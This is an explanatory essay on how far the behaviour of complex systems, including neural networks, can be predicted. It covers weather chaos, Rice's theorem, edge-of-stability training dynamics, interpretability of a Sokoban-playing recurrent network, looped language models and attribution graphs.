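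Machine learning has added to this progress. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reported that it beat the leading numerical forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead to show how likely different outcomes are. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found that it beat the leading numerical system that also produces many forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

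It is less certain how much further ahead forecasts could reach. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) states that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the weather more than ten days out, but gives no source for the figure. Ten days is closer to what forecasters can do now than to a fixed limit. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated from high-resolution simulations that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days. A tenfold reduction is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add at most about a day and a half.

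The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the logistic map, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that each improvement in measurement would therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if halving the measurement error added four days, the next halving two, the next one, and so on, the total could never exceed eight days. On this view, no improvement in measurement can extend forecasts past a certain limit, which researchers have usually put at about two weeks. That would be a fundamental barrier to predicting the weather at a given place on a given day.

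Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). For dates in 2020, they adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on weather that had not yet happened. The same starting conditions reduced the errors of Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, by at most 21 per cent. Many of the adjustments therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements.

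Machine-learned models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physical models, so relying on it would lead to the false conclusion that the weather is predictable without limit. When the starting errors were as large as today's, it behaved much like the physical models. A two-week limit therefore remains the better-supported estimate, although the evidence for it also comes from models.

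AI Impacts points out that people can sometimes control what they cannot predict. Pinball players cannot plan a shot several bounces ahead, but they do better if they react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

### What the formal results imply for AI

A trained network is more like Rule 110 than like the weather, because a computer stores its weights exactly. An agent also depends on the outside world, which nobody can measure exactly, so predictions of its behavior can fail in the ways that predictions of Rule 110 and of the weather do.

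Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result about halting to other properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever output the command "delete". For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, discards M's output, and then outputs "delete" if M halts. Running the checker on the new program would show whether M halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M, so no such checker can exist.

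The theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. A single forward pass always ends and accepts only a limited amount of text, so in principle someone could check every possible input. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes. Even then, it does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, or building agents to make such proofs easier.

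Finding an explanation inside a network can also be hard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour by itself. A network with only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of neurons. Clever methods don't have to try them all, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proved that many versions of the search are intractable under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Many remain intractable when approximate answers are allowed.

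They studied simple feed-forward networks, which have no feedback loops, so the difficulty does not come from feedback. They also found easier versions of the problem. For example, finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is intractable, but a computer can efficiently find a circuit with at least one part whose removal would stop it from producing the behaviour. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know where to intervene in a network.

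These worst-case results show that no method of a certain kind works on every program or every network. The networks that developers actually train might be easier to analyse than the worst case, but only studying them can settle whether they are.

These results apply to machines as well as people. Rice's theorem also limits an AI system that monitors other AI systems, and a more intelligent forecaster still has to start from imperfect measurements. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead its own predictions will hold. Weather services work without such a guarantee and judge their forecasts by comparing thousands of past ones with what happened.

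Overseers can do something similar with AI. If they test a system on 3,000 randomly chosen requests and it handles all of them correctly, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. They can also rely on a hard limit, such as the purchasing agent's spending cap, which holds whatever the system does. The estimated failure rate no longer applies if the requests change, or if someone searches for inputs that make the system fail. *The Role of Rigor* notes that such inputs are easy to construct for neural networks but hard to characterize or prevent.

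## The training of a neural network

The developers of a neural network know the rules of its training as completely as anyone knows Rule 110. They have the starting weights, the data and the update rule, and they can run the program again. Stein and Raidl argue that developers still often fail to understand or anticipate how training will go, and call this learning opacity. They trace it to three properties that training shares with ecosystems and other complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to surroundings (for a network, its training data). They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because networks could not learn in the same way without these properties.

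Learning opacity is different from the opacity of the finished network. Someone might know how a network recognizes cats without knowing why it took 10,000 steps to learn this instead of 1,000. Running the training shows what happens, but Stein and Raidl also ask for what they call pragmatic understanding, which a researcher has if they can foresee the typical consequences of a set-up without exact calculation and can steer the process towards the desired behaviour.

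### Starting weights, feedback and data

Training starts from random weights, drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment in which a network learned with one distribution but failed to learn with another that differed in a single parameter. In another study, the choice of distribution changed the error on new examples by up to 12 per cent. Stein and Raidl say finding the right distribution is often guesswork.

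A short calculation can predict some of these failures, however. Suppose each neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero and variance v, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. On average, each layer then multiplies the mean square of the signals by nv/2. The mean square stays the same from layer to layer if v = 2/n, but halves at every layer if v = 1/n, so that less than a billionth remains after 30 layers. Training is therefore very sensitive to v, but a researcher who knows this rule can choose v correctly before starting.

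Training involves feedback because the gradient that changes the weights also depends on them. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to learn to turn 1 into 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The slope of the loss is b(ab − 1) with respect to a and a(ab − 1) with respect to b, so each weight affects how the other will change. In a large network, the update to each weight can depend on all the others.

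According to Stein and Raidl, feedback like this often prevents scientists from finding a formula for a natural system, so they simulate it instead. Machine learning researchers can study training runs directly, so they don't need a separate simulation. But they lack a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change, so they repeat experiments and generalize from the results. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 critique which found that these researchers often design experiments to favour the result they want, concentrate on performance, define their concepts loosely and overstate their statistical tests.

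These are good reasons to doubt particular findings, but they reflect a gap in our tools, and better experiments could correct much of it. Stein and Raidl say only that feedback might explain why there is no workable theory. Feedback does not always rule out a formula, as the delayed thermostat shows.

In one experiment on the effects of training data, a network learned to classify shapes by training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it classified new shapes depended on when it switched to the second set. In another experiment, by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

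Stein and Raidl point out that nobody could have foreseen this effect by looking at the image. But Koh and Liang had found the change by calculating how alterations to a training image would affect the network's predictions, which let them predict the effect well enough to produce it on purpose.

### The edge of stability

Training at the "edge of stability" allows a closer test of Stein and Raidl's argument. They list it among the phenomena that researchers have worked hard to explain. It combines feedback with sensitivity to small differences, and researchers now have a fairly good theory of it.

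One example is a single weight x with the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope at x is hx, so gradient descent with learning rate e subtracts e·h·x, and each step multiplies x by 1 − eh. With e = 0.1 and h = 19, the factor is −0.9. The weight crosses the minimum at x = 0 on every step and lands a little closer to it each time. After 50 steps, about half a per cent of the original distance remains. With h = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown about 117-fold. The weight stops converging once h reaches 2/e, which is 20 here. Giladi and colleagues' formula for delayed training gives the same limit when the delay is zero.

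A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these is its sharpness. Traditional theory suggested that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/e. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, reported that the sharpness instead rose past this limit. Training became unstable but did not diverge, and the sharpness then hovered around the limit while the loss continued to fall over the long run.

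Researchers call this upward drift in sharpness progressive sharpening. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, so cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, moves the limit from 20 to 40. When experimenters lowered the rate, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. The cause of the drift remains unexplained, according to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024).

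*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the opposing process as a balancing loop in which swings across the valley move the network towards places where the valley is less steep. Traditional theory leaves out this loop because it treats the curvature as fixed around the current weights.

An example with two weights shows how this works. Let the curvature h itself be a weight, and let the loss be ½hx² − 5h. The second term stands in for progressive sharpening, because it makes the loss fall as h rises. With e = 0.1, gradient descent gives

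x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1·h(t))·x(t)

h(t+1) = h(t) + 0.5 − 0.05·x(t)².

At each step the drift adds 0.5 to the curvature and the swings subtract 0.05x², whichever side of the valley the weight is on. Starting from x = 1 and h = 20, this produces:

| Step | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 20.0 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Size of x | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

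At first the swings are too small to affect the curvature much, and it climbs well past 20. Above 20 the swings grow, and because their effect is proportional to the square of their size, a swing eight times as large lowers the curvature 64 times as fast. The curvature then drops far below 20, the swings die away and the drift takes over again. As with the delayed thermostat, the correction comes late and overshoots. This example exaggerates the effect to fit it into a few steps, and its later cycles would be more violent.

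Cohen and colleagues show the same sequence in a vision transformer, a network that classifies images, trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The swings grew until the loss began to rise. The sharpness then fell below the limit, and the swings shrank. At about step 3,600, the sharpness along a second direction also reached the limit.

The exact path is hard to predict even when only one direction is at the limit, because small differences at the start have large effects later. With k directions at the limit, the number of interacting quantities grows in proportion to k², and the behaviour is often chaotic. The research supports Stein and Raidl on this point.

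### Predicting the average path

The average path is much easier to predict. In the two-weight example, a person can calculate the average size of the swings without following the cycle. Over any period in which h ends where it began, the additions and subtractions must cancel, so 0.05x² must average 0.5 and x² must average 10. Over the first 12 steps, which bring h almost back to 20, x² averages 9.6.

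Cohen and colleagues built a general theory on this idea. Researchers had usually approximated gradient descent by gradient flow, the smooth path that training would follow if its steps were infinitely small. Gradient flow is accurate while the sharpness is below the limit, but afterwards the real network goes somewhere else. The new theory replaces it with a "central flow", which adds a pressure towards lower sharpness. With one direction at the limit, the weights w follow

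dw/dt = −e·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S).

L is the loss, S is the sharpness, and ∇ marks the direction in which each rises fastest. σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The theory gives it the only value that stops the sharpness from rising past 2/e:

σ² = 2·(∇S · (−∇L)) / |∇S|².

The numerator reflects how fast gradient flow would increase the sharpness. In the two-weight example, the formula gives 2·5/1 = 10, the same answer as before. When several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ². This matrix must keep every curvature from rising past the limit and allow swings only in directions that have reached it.

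The size of the swings also determines how much they add to the loss. A swing of size x adds ½hx². Since h is 2/e at the limit, the average addition is σ²/e. Adding this to the loss on the central path gives the smoothed loss curve that a developer would see during training.

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on six kinds of network. Three classified images from a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and the other three, including a transformer, learned to sort sequences. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training, much closer than gradient flow did. It also predicted the smoothed loss, the network's outputs and the size of the swings in each direction, although the individual swings looked erratic.

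A developer who wants the loss curve will get it faster by training the network than by calculating its central flow. The calculation requires repeated estimates of the network's sharpest directions and of how their curvatures change, so it takes far more computation than the training itself. Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks.

The theory is more useful for the pragmatic understanding that Stein and Raidl ask for. It shows, for example, that a higher learning rate moves the network along its path faster and also lowers the limit on sharpness, which changes the path. The theory also explains how training can make progress while the loss goes up. The loss on the central path never rises, so a temporary increase comes from the swings around that path.

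The effects of the pressure towards lower sharpness can be hard to guess. It slows plain gradient descent at any given point, because it cancels part of the gradient. But it can speed up RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. When Cohen and colleagues removed the pressure from their equations for RMSProp, the simulated network moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly.

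### Where the theory stops

The central flow relies on the observation that the sharpness stays near the limit, and its derivation is informal. Raphaël Berthier partly filled this gap in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), which describes a limiting case where gradient descent formally becomes the central flow. His analysis separates the side-to-side jumps at every step, the slower growth and shrinking of those jumps, and the still slower drift of their centre.

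Other models follow how the swings grow and shrink, which the central flow averages out. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swings its own equation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness, and the model reproduces how sharpness overshoots the limit and falls back. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive positions of the network as the ends of a rod and calculates how the rod's midpoint and length change.

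In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) showed that averaging a rod flow over the cycles of growing and shrinking swings gives the central flow. They also extended both methods to momentum and to Adam, a widely used optimizer that includes momentum. At a common momentum setting of 0.9, the curvature limit for Adam is 38/e instead of 2/e, with curvature measured relative to Adam's own step sizes.

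They tested their models on three small networks trained on 5,000 images. The largest network had 156,710 weights. Each forecast started from the real weights 500 or 1,000 steps before the network reached the limit and continued for 1,500 or 3,000 steps past that point. For plain gradient descent, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the real path than gradient flow did. For Adam, they were 20 to 30 times closer than the equivalent smooth approximation on two of the networks and about six times closer on the third.

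The forecasts got worse as more directions reached the limit. In a longer run, the error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached it and roughly doubled when a third did. Even then, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than gradient flow did.

The original central flow also becomes less accurate at high learning rates. Real training sometimes diverges suddenly halfway through, which never happens in a central flow. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a corrected theory could predict these failures or whether the real path is too chaotic for any smooth curve to approximate. Their theory also often fails for networks with abrupt components, such as neurons that output zero for every negative sum.

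The largest gap in all these models is the assumption that every training step uses all the data. Developers normally use a small random batch at each step, which makes the path partly random. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether such training oscillates around any predictable path. They suggest that a theory might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it could not predict the weights.

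### Forecasting losses and abilities

Developers can also forecast a large model's loss without a theory of the path training takes. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the final losses, and extend it to the larger model. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing has multiplied the loss by 0.9, taking it from 3.00 to 2.70 and then 2.43. Extending the curve gives 2.19 for the next tenfold increase. This method can work even if nobody can predict a single weight, as long as the details of each run have little effect on the final loss and the trend continues.

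Knowing the future loss is not enough to tell when a model will gain a particular ability. A language model's loss is an average over all the text it predicts, so the model could become much better at arithmetic while the average barely moves. An ability may also require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy per step it will succeed 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. Measuring the separate steps would therefore give some warning of an ability that might seem to appear suddenly if researchers measured only completed tasks.

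Such measurements may not be available for every ability. Stein and Raidl's list of puzzling phenomena also includes grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. The loss on the training examples is already low by then, so it is of little use for forecasting the change. Another measurement might work better, and until researchers rule that out, the failure to forecast the change is not evidence of a fundamental barrier.

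### Whether learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl are right that developers cannot simply remove the properties they describe, because a network that was insensitive to its data would learn nothing. But their conclusion also requires that people cannot learn to understand the effects of these properties while they remain. The edge of stability is a counterexample, because the feedback that controls the sharpness is still there, and researchers can now explain it and predict its average effects.

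Stein and Raidl cite the central flows research as evidence that researchers struggle to describe in detail how a realistic network's weights change. The research supports this, but its main finding is that the average path is often much easier to describe. Elsewhere, Stein and Raidl note that ecologists can find equations for whole populations of predators and prey without following each animal, and suggest that choosing the right level of detail might help with neural networks too. This is in some tension with their warning that attempts to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable algorithms from the outset, "might be a pipe dream".

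They also say that learning opacity does not come from a cognitive limitation. Yet they define pragmatic understanding by what a researcher can foresee without exact calculation, which depends partly on what the researcher knows and can work out in their head. A student who has learned the 2/e rule can foresee that halving the learning rate will let the sharpness rise to about twice its old level, so the same training process is less opaque to the student than it was before.

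The argument that opacity is permanent is strongest for the exact path the weights take during training. Even with complete access to the program, nobody can say in advance where each weight will be after 10,000 steps. When the path is chaotic, the only known way to find out is to run the training, and a second run may differ if the computer rounds its numbers differently. This could be a fundamental barrier to predicting the exact path, but nobody has proved that it is.

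It is also unclear how widely any explanation of training will apply. Stein and Raidl know of no study that tests whether such explanations still hold when the training data or their order changes. The central flow worked for both pictures and sorting, which is mildly encouraging. But those tests used all the data at every step, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing the order of examples, one of the main sensitivities that Stein and Raidl describe.

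## A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can study a trained network even when nobody can predict the exact path of its training. One of the best-explained networks with internal feedback loops plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets. The worker can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A player therefore has to look many moves ahead.

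### The loops in the network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by reinforcement learning on boards of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. The network gained reward for putting boxes on targets and lost a little with every step. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no procedure for searching through moves, because they wanted to know whether it would learn to plan anyway.

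For each move, the network takes in a picture of the board and runs its three layers in order, three times. It then gives a probability for each of the four directions. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. Each layer stores its results in 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board.

Several connections form loops. Each layer's results at one tick feed into the same layer at the next, and the third layer's results go back to the first. Each layer also receives a summary of its own earlier results across the whole board. The network keeps its memory between moves, so these loops run for the whole game. Another loop passes through the game, because each move changes the next picture the network receives.

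The original network has 2,042,376 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, while a network without recurrent loops solved 96 per cent with about 25 times as many parameters. When Guez and colleagues made the worker stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the DRC solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. This suggests that the loops perform useful computation while the board stays the same, but it doesn't show what they compute.

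### Reading plans with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC and searched its internal state for plans. For every square, they looked there for information about whether the worker would later push a box off it and in which direction, and whether the worker would step onto it and from which side.

The answers came from linear probes, which multiply the 32 numbers for a square by fixed weights and add up the results. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Probes applied to the network's internal state did far better than probes applied to the picture of the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

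When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they form routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the worker's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. Bush and colleagues also held the worker still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows matched the worker's later moves more and more closely.

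A probe could still be reading something that accompanies the plan without affecting the moves. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the worker could take a short or a long route, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route:

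| Layer altered | Worker's route | Worker's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained Guez's design with 1.29 million parameters and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the network's moves was harder, as edits based on the box probe produced the intended move 49 per cent of the time and edits based on the worker probe only 7 per cent. Bush's high figures for the worker may therefore be partly due to the simple levels, although the two teams also used different networks and counted success differently.

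The probes helped explain why the worker sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though this reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times. Making the worker wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles, so most of these early circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan.

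But in 2024 they found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing plans.

### How the network builds a route

A year later, much of the same team found such a mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read many of them without a probe. For example, a strong value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there. They call the channels that hold routes path channels. To check the labels, they edited channels to make the network choose a different move:

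| What the channels record | Channels | Edits that changed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Future box pushes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future worker moves | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | n/a |
| Next move, at the worker's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or worker | 8 | n/a |
| No clear meaning | 21 | n/a |

The score for worker moves is lower partly because those channels affect the next move only when the worker is not pushing a box.

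The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights it uses to calculate a square's new value from the old values on and around it. It applies the same kernels to every square. The board below is a simplified illustration, not one of the test levels, and it has walls on all four sides.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worker | | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | |
| 4 | | | wall | target |

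The network first marks possible pushes near boxes and targets. Here it marks "right" and "down" on the box's square, B2. It also marks "down" on D3, because a box pushed down from there lands on the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen each route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. "Right" spreads from B2 to C2, and "down" spreads from B2 to B3 and from D3 back to D2. Other kernels add turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's, so the "down" on D2 supports the "right" on C2. The "right" moves from the box and the "down" moves to the target now form a complete route: right, right, down, down.

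The other route runs from B2 through B3 to B4, where walls block the box below and to the right. The walls put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extended the route carry these values back along it, from B4 to B3 to B2, so the route fades. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

Different directions on the same square also suppress each other. On B2, "right" is now stronger than "down" and removes what remains of it. The network copies the box's route into the worker's channels, shifted by one square because the worker has to stand behind the box. To push the box right, the worker must stand on A2. The last channels pick out the first step toward A2, and the worker moves down from A1.

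The suppression between directions forms a reinforcing loop, even though both its links are negative. If "right" grows, it lowers "down", and a weaker "down" does less to hold "right" back. Suppose each direction loses half of the other's strength at every tick:

r(t+1) = r(t) − 0.5·d(t)

d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.5·r(t).

The difference between "right" and "down" then grows by half at every tick. They start at 1.00 and 0.90, then become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.35 and 0.13, and then 0.29 and −0.05. In the real network, each direction also strengthens itself, so the stronger direction does not fade like this.

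Some later paths need protection from this competition. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second push until the first is over.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They erased what the 59 path channels had stored, but let the network recalculate these channels from the recent picture and the other channels. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

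Other tests changed single parts of the mechanism. On a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on the slightly stronger one within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In another level, they replaced the negative values at a wall with positive ones, and the planned route went through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of change prevented backtracking in 85 per cent of cases when made in the long-term channels, but only 49 per cent when made in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

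The mechanism also predicts an unusual mistake. The network has no stored preference for short routes, and usually takes them only because they join up first. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a half-built plan with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network took the longer route, but switched to the shorter one when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two.

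They also used the explanation to repair a failure. The network cannot solve simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the values fade as a route gets longer. In feedback terms, the gain is too low. For example, if each new square received 80 per cent of the last one's strength, only 3.5 per cent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80 per cent to 96, and 54 per cent would remain after 15 squares. With its weights multiplied by 1.2 and a substitute output stage for large boards, the real network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25.

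Too much gain causes a different failure. According to the paper's appendix, at a factor of 1.4 the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a closed circuit while values elsewhere changed chaotically. In the main text, however, the network solves a board of that size with the same factor, so the safe limit is unclear.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues give no overall figure for how much of the network's behaviour they have explained. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels (22 per cent), but the unexplained share of behaviour could be larger or smaller, because some channels matter much more than others. Their labels also leave out much of the detail. Values calculated from the board and the future moves with a simple formula had a correlation with the real ones of 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for worker channels. They consider these lower bounds, since the formula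 ignores rejected routes and how plans develop.

The gaps include some of the network's actual moves. The worker sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then comes back to the first, and the explanation does not cover when it switches. Moving the worker or an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen plan for no reason the researchers could find.

### Why researchers could explain this network

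The network is small enough for people to inspect every channel. They can also run it on any level they design, as often as they like, with one connection cut or one value changed. Most of the evidence above comes from reruns of this kind.

Bush and colleagues could tell what to look for from the task itself, since anyone who knows Sokoban can guess that a plan must include where each box will go. They could then check a probe against the worker's later moves. The network's layout helped even more. Each channel is a map of the board, although some maps are off by a square or two, so a researcher can lay the map over the level and see a route. The same numbers in a long list would have been much harder to interpret.

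The loops did little to prevent an explanation. The network uses the same kernels at every tick and on every square, so an explanation of one small step covers thousands of repetitions. The mechanism also doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, since Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game, and the team warns that other designs may learn different methods.

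The change between 2024 and 2025 is a clear case of a tool gap. The 2024 probes mixed the path channels with others that varied along with them. In 2025, the team read the channels and kernels directly and found competing routes it had missed.

### Predicting a move without running the network

Someone who can see the path channels of a running network can often predict its moves far in advance. But the network has to run for the channels to fill, so this is aided prediction.

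A person with only the board and the explanation can do less. On a 10 by 10 board, the hidden state contains 9,600 numbers that may all change at every tick, and nobody could calculate those changes in their head. A person can instead think in whole routes, as in the illustration, which are useful chunks in the psychological sense.

On easy levels, however, such predictions would succeed mostly because people know Sokoban, since the network usually does what a sensible player would do. The explanation helps most where the network differs from such a player. Someone who knows it can predict that the network will fail on long zigzags, and that when "down" and "right" are equally good, "down" tends to win because the kernels for "down" are slightly stronger. They would still be unsure about the order of the boxes, and about the first move if the network had not yet settled on one of the competing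 routes. An experimenter could measure the benefit of the explanation by comparing the predictions of people who know the mechanism with those of people who know only the rules.

Running a copy of the network is simpler, but internal plans can help when nobody can copy the agent's surroundings. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared predicting agents' behavior from their internal states with simulating the agents in a learned model of their world. When that model was poor, predictions of actions from internal plans were less affected than simulation. Agents designed to plan explicitly were also easier to predict from their plans than other agents were from their neurons.

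### Language models that repeat their layers

Some language models now contain similar loops. A looped language model runs some of its layers several times for each token, which allows more computation without more stored weights. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two blocks of layers process the input, four repeat a variable number of times, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, that makes 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 blocks in sequence, but only eight distinct sets of weights. The paper describes attempts to decode the state between blocks into words, much as the Sokoban probes decode that network's state into moves.

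Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that in many of the looped models they studied, each repeated layer settles towards its own fixed point, a state that further repetitions leave unchanged. Once the layers have settled, the model goes through the same cycle of states on every pass. They also found that each pass tends to repeat the stages of processing seen in ordinary models, so methods developed for those models may carry over. However, knowing that the state will settle is not enough to predict what the model will write.

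Interventions may be harder to interpret in looped models. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping layers damaged looped models more than a comparable ordinary model, possibly because a change to a repeated layer takes effect on every pass. A researcher would then see the combined result of many changes.

Nobody appears to have explained a looped language model in as much detail as the Sokoban network. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, applied five methods of analysis to eight such models and describe the field as in its infancy. They say that little is known about whether the repetitions improve the models' abilities, or whether the models remain stable when a prompt changes slightly. Researchers can train probes on these models too, but they must first decide what to look for. In Sokoban they can choose from a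 short list of directions and squares, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model might be working out before it writes a word.

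## A language model and the attempt to trace its computation

A single forward pass of a standard transformer contains no feedback loop, yet people find a pass through a large language model very hard to follow. Most of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them reveals little. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that breaks the computation into more readable parts and looks for the links between them. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of steps that led from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

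### Building an attribution graph

A transformer has attention layers, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to stand in for the MLP layers. They call its units features, and each should ideally respond to one thing that a person can name, such as Texas. For layer ℓ, the substitute calculates

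a(ℓ) = f(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ).

Here x(ℓ) is the model's state at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the activity of the features, and f sets weak activity to zero. E and D are learned weights. Features from any earlier layer can contribute to the output ŷ(ℓ), which should match the output of the real MLP layer. Training penalizes mismatches. It also penalizes feature activity, because a person could not read even a perfect copy if it used thousands of features for every word.

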